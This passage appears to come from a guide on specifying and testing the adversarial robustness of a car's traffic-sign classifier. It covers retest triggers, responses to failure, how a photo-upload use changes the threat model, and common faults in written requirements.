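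| The supplier retrains or updates the model | All three tests, with fresh pictures |
| New data arrive, such as a redesigned sign | The distances between classes, then all three tests |
| The car gets a different camera | All three tests, with pictures from that camera |
| The map supplier changes its service | The track test |
| Cars in use start to misread more signs | An investigation, then whichever tests it calls into question |
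| The reader gets a new use | Everything, starting with the threat model |
| A year passes without any of these | The sticker test, using the best attacks then known |

The requirement should also specify what happens if the model fails to meet it. For deployed machine learning models, Owotogbe and colleagues mention stopping a release, pausing operation or going back to an earlier version. Going back doesn't help the car maker if a new attack works on every version. The reader trained on stickers stops being worthwhile if its accuracy under attack falls below 60%. The car maker could decide now that, below this point, its cars will show only readings that agree with the map until an update is ready.

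A new use can reverse the result. Suppose the car maker sells the three readers to a website that maps speed limits from photographs anyone can upload. Uploaders control every pixel. The site displays each photograph beside its reading, so visitors would notice an obvious forgery. In a trial, they noticed pixel changes larger than 4/255 on the plain white of a speed-limit sign. One upload in 100 is an attack, and an error under attack does ten times as much harm as any other (all these figures are invented). Per 10,000 uploads, the ordinary reader does 1,049 units of harm, the one trained on stickers 929, and the one trained on both stickers and pixel changes 636. The website needs the third reader and a pass mark at 4/255, which is below the limit of 7/255. It would learn almost nothing about its own safety from the car maker's test report.

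### Common faults in written requirements

Most faults in a requirement come to light only when somebody tries to apply it:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The budget has no distance function or unit | Two testers get very different results for the same model |
| The budget comes from a benchmark | Nobody can say which attacker has that limit |
| The budget is too large for the data | No model passes, or the one that does ignores changes that alter a sign's meaning |
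| One average covers all errors | The reader passes although a certain sticker turns every 30 into an 80 |
| Blank answers don't count as errors | The supplier passes with a reader that hardly ever shows a sign |
| The attack has no stated version or settings | A longer run, or another program's version of the attack, finds many more failures |
| There is no sample size or decision rule | At a measured 80.3%, the supplier claims a pass and the buyer a failure |
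| The supplier has seen the test pictures | Accuracy drops on fresh ones |
| The test covers the model but the promise covers the car | The model passes and the cars still show wrong signs |
| There are no exclusions | Failures in use cluster at dusk, which nobody tested |
| The result has no version or expiry date | The certificate describes software that no car still runs |

A buyer can find many of these faults before signing. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that researchers give several auditors the same system and compare their scopes, tests and conclusions. The car maker can do this on a small scale by asking two testers to write test plans from its draft without talking to each other. Wherever the plans differ in a way that could change the result, it should revise the wording.
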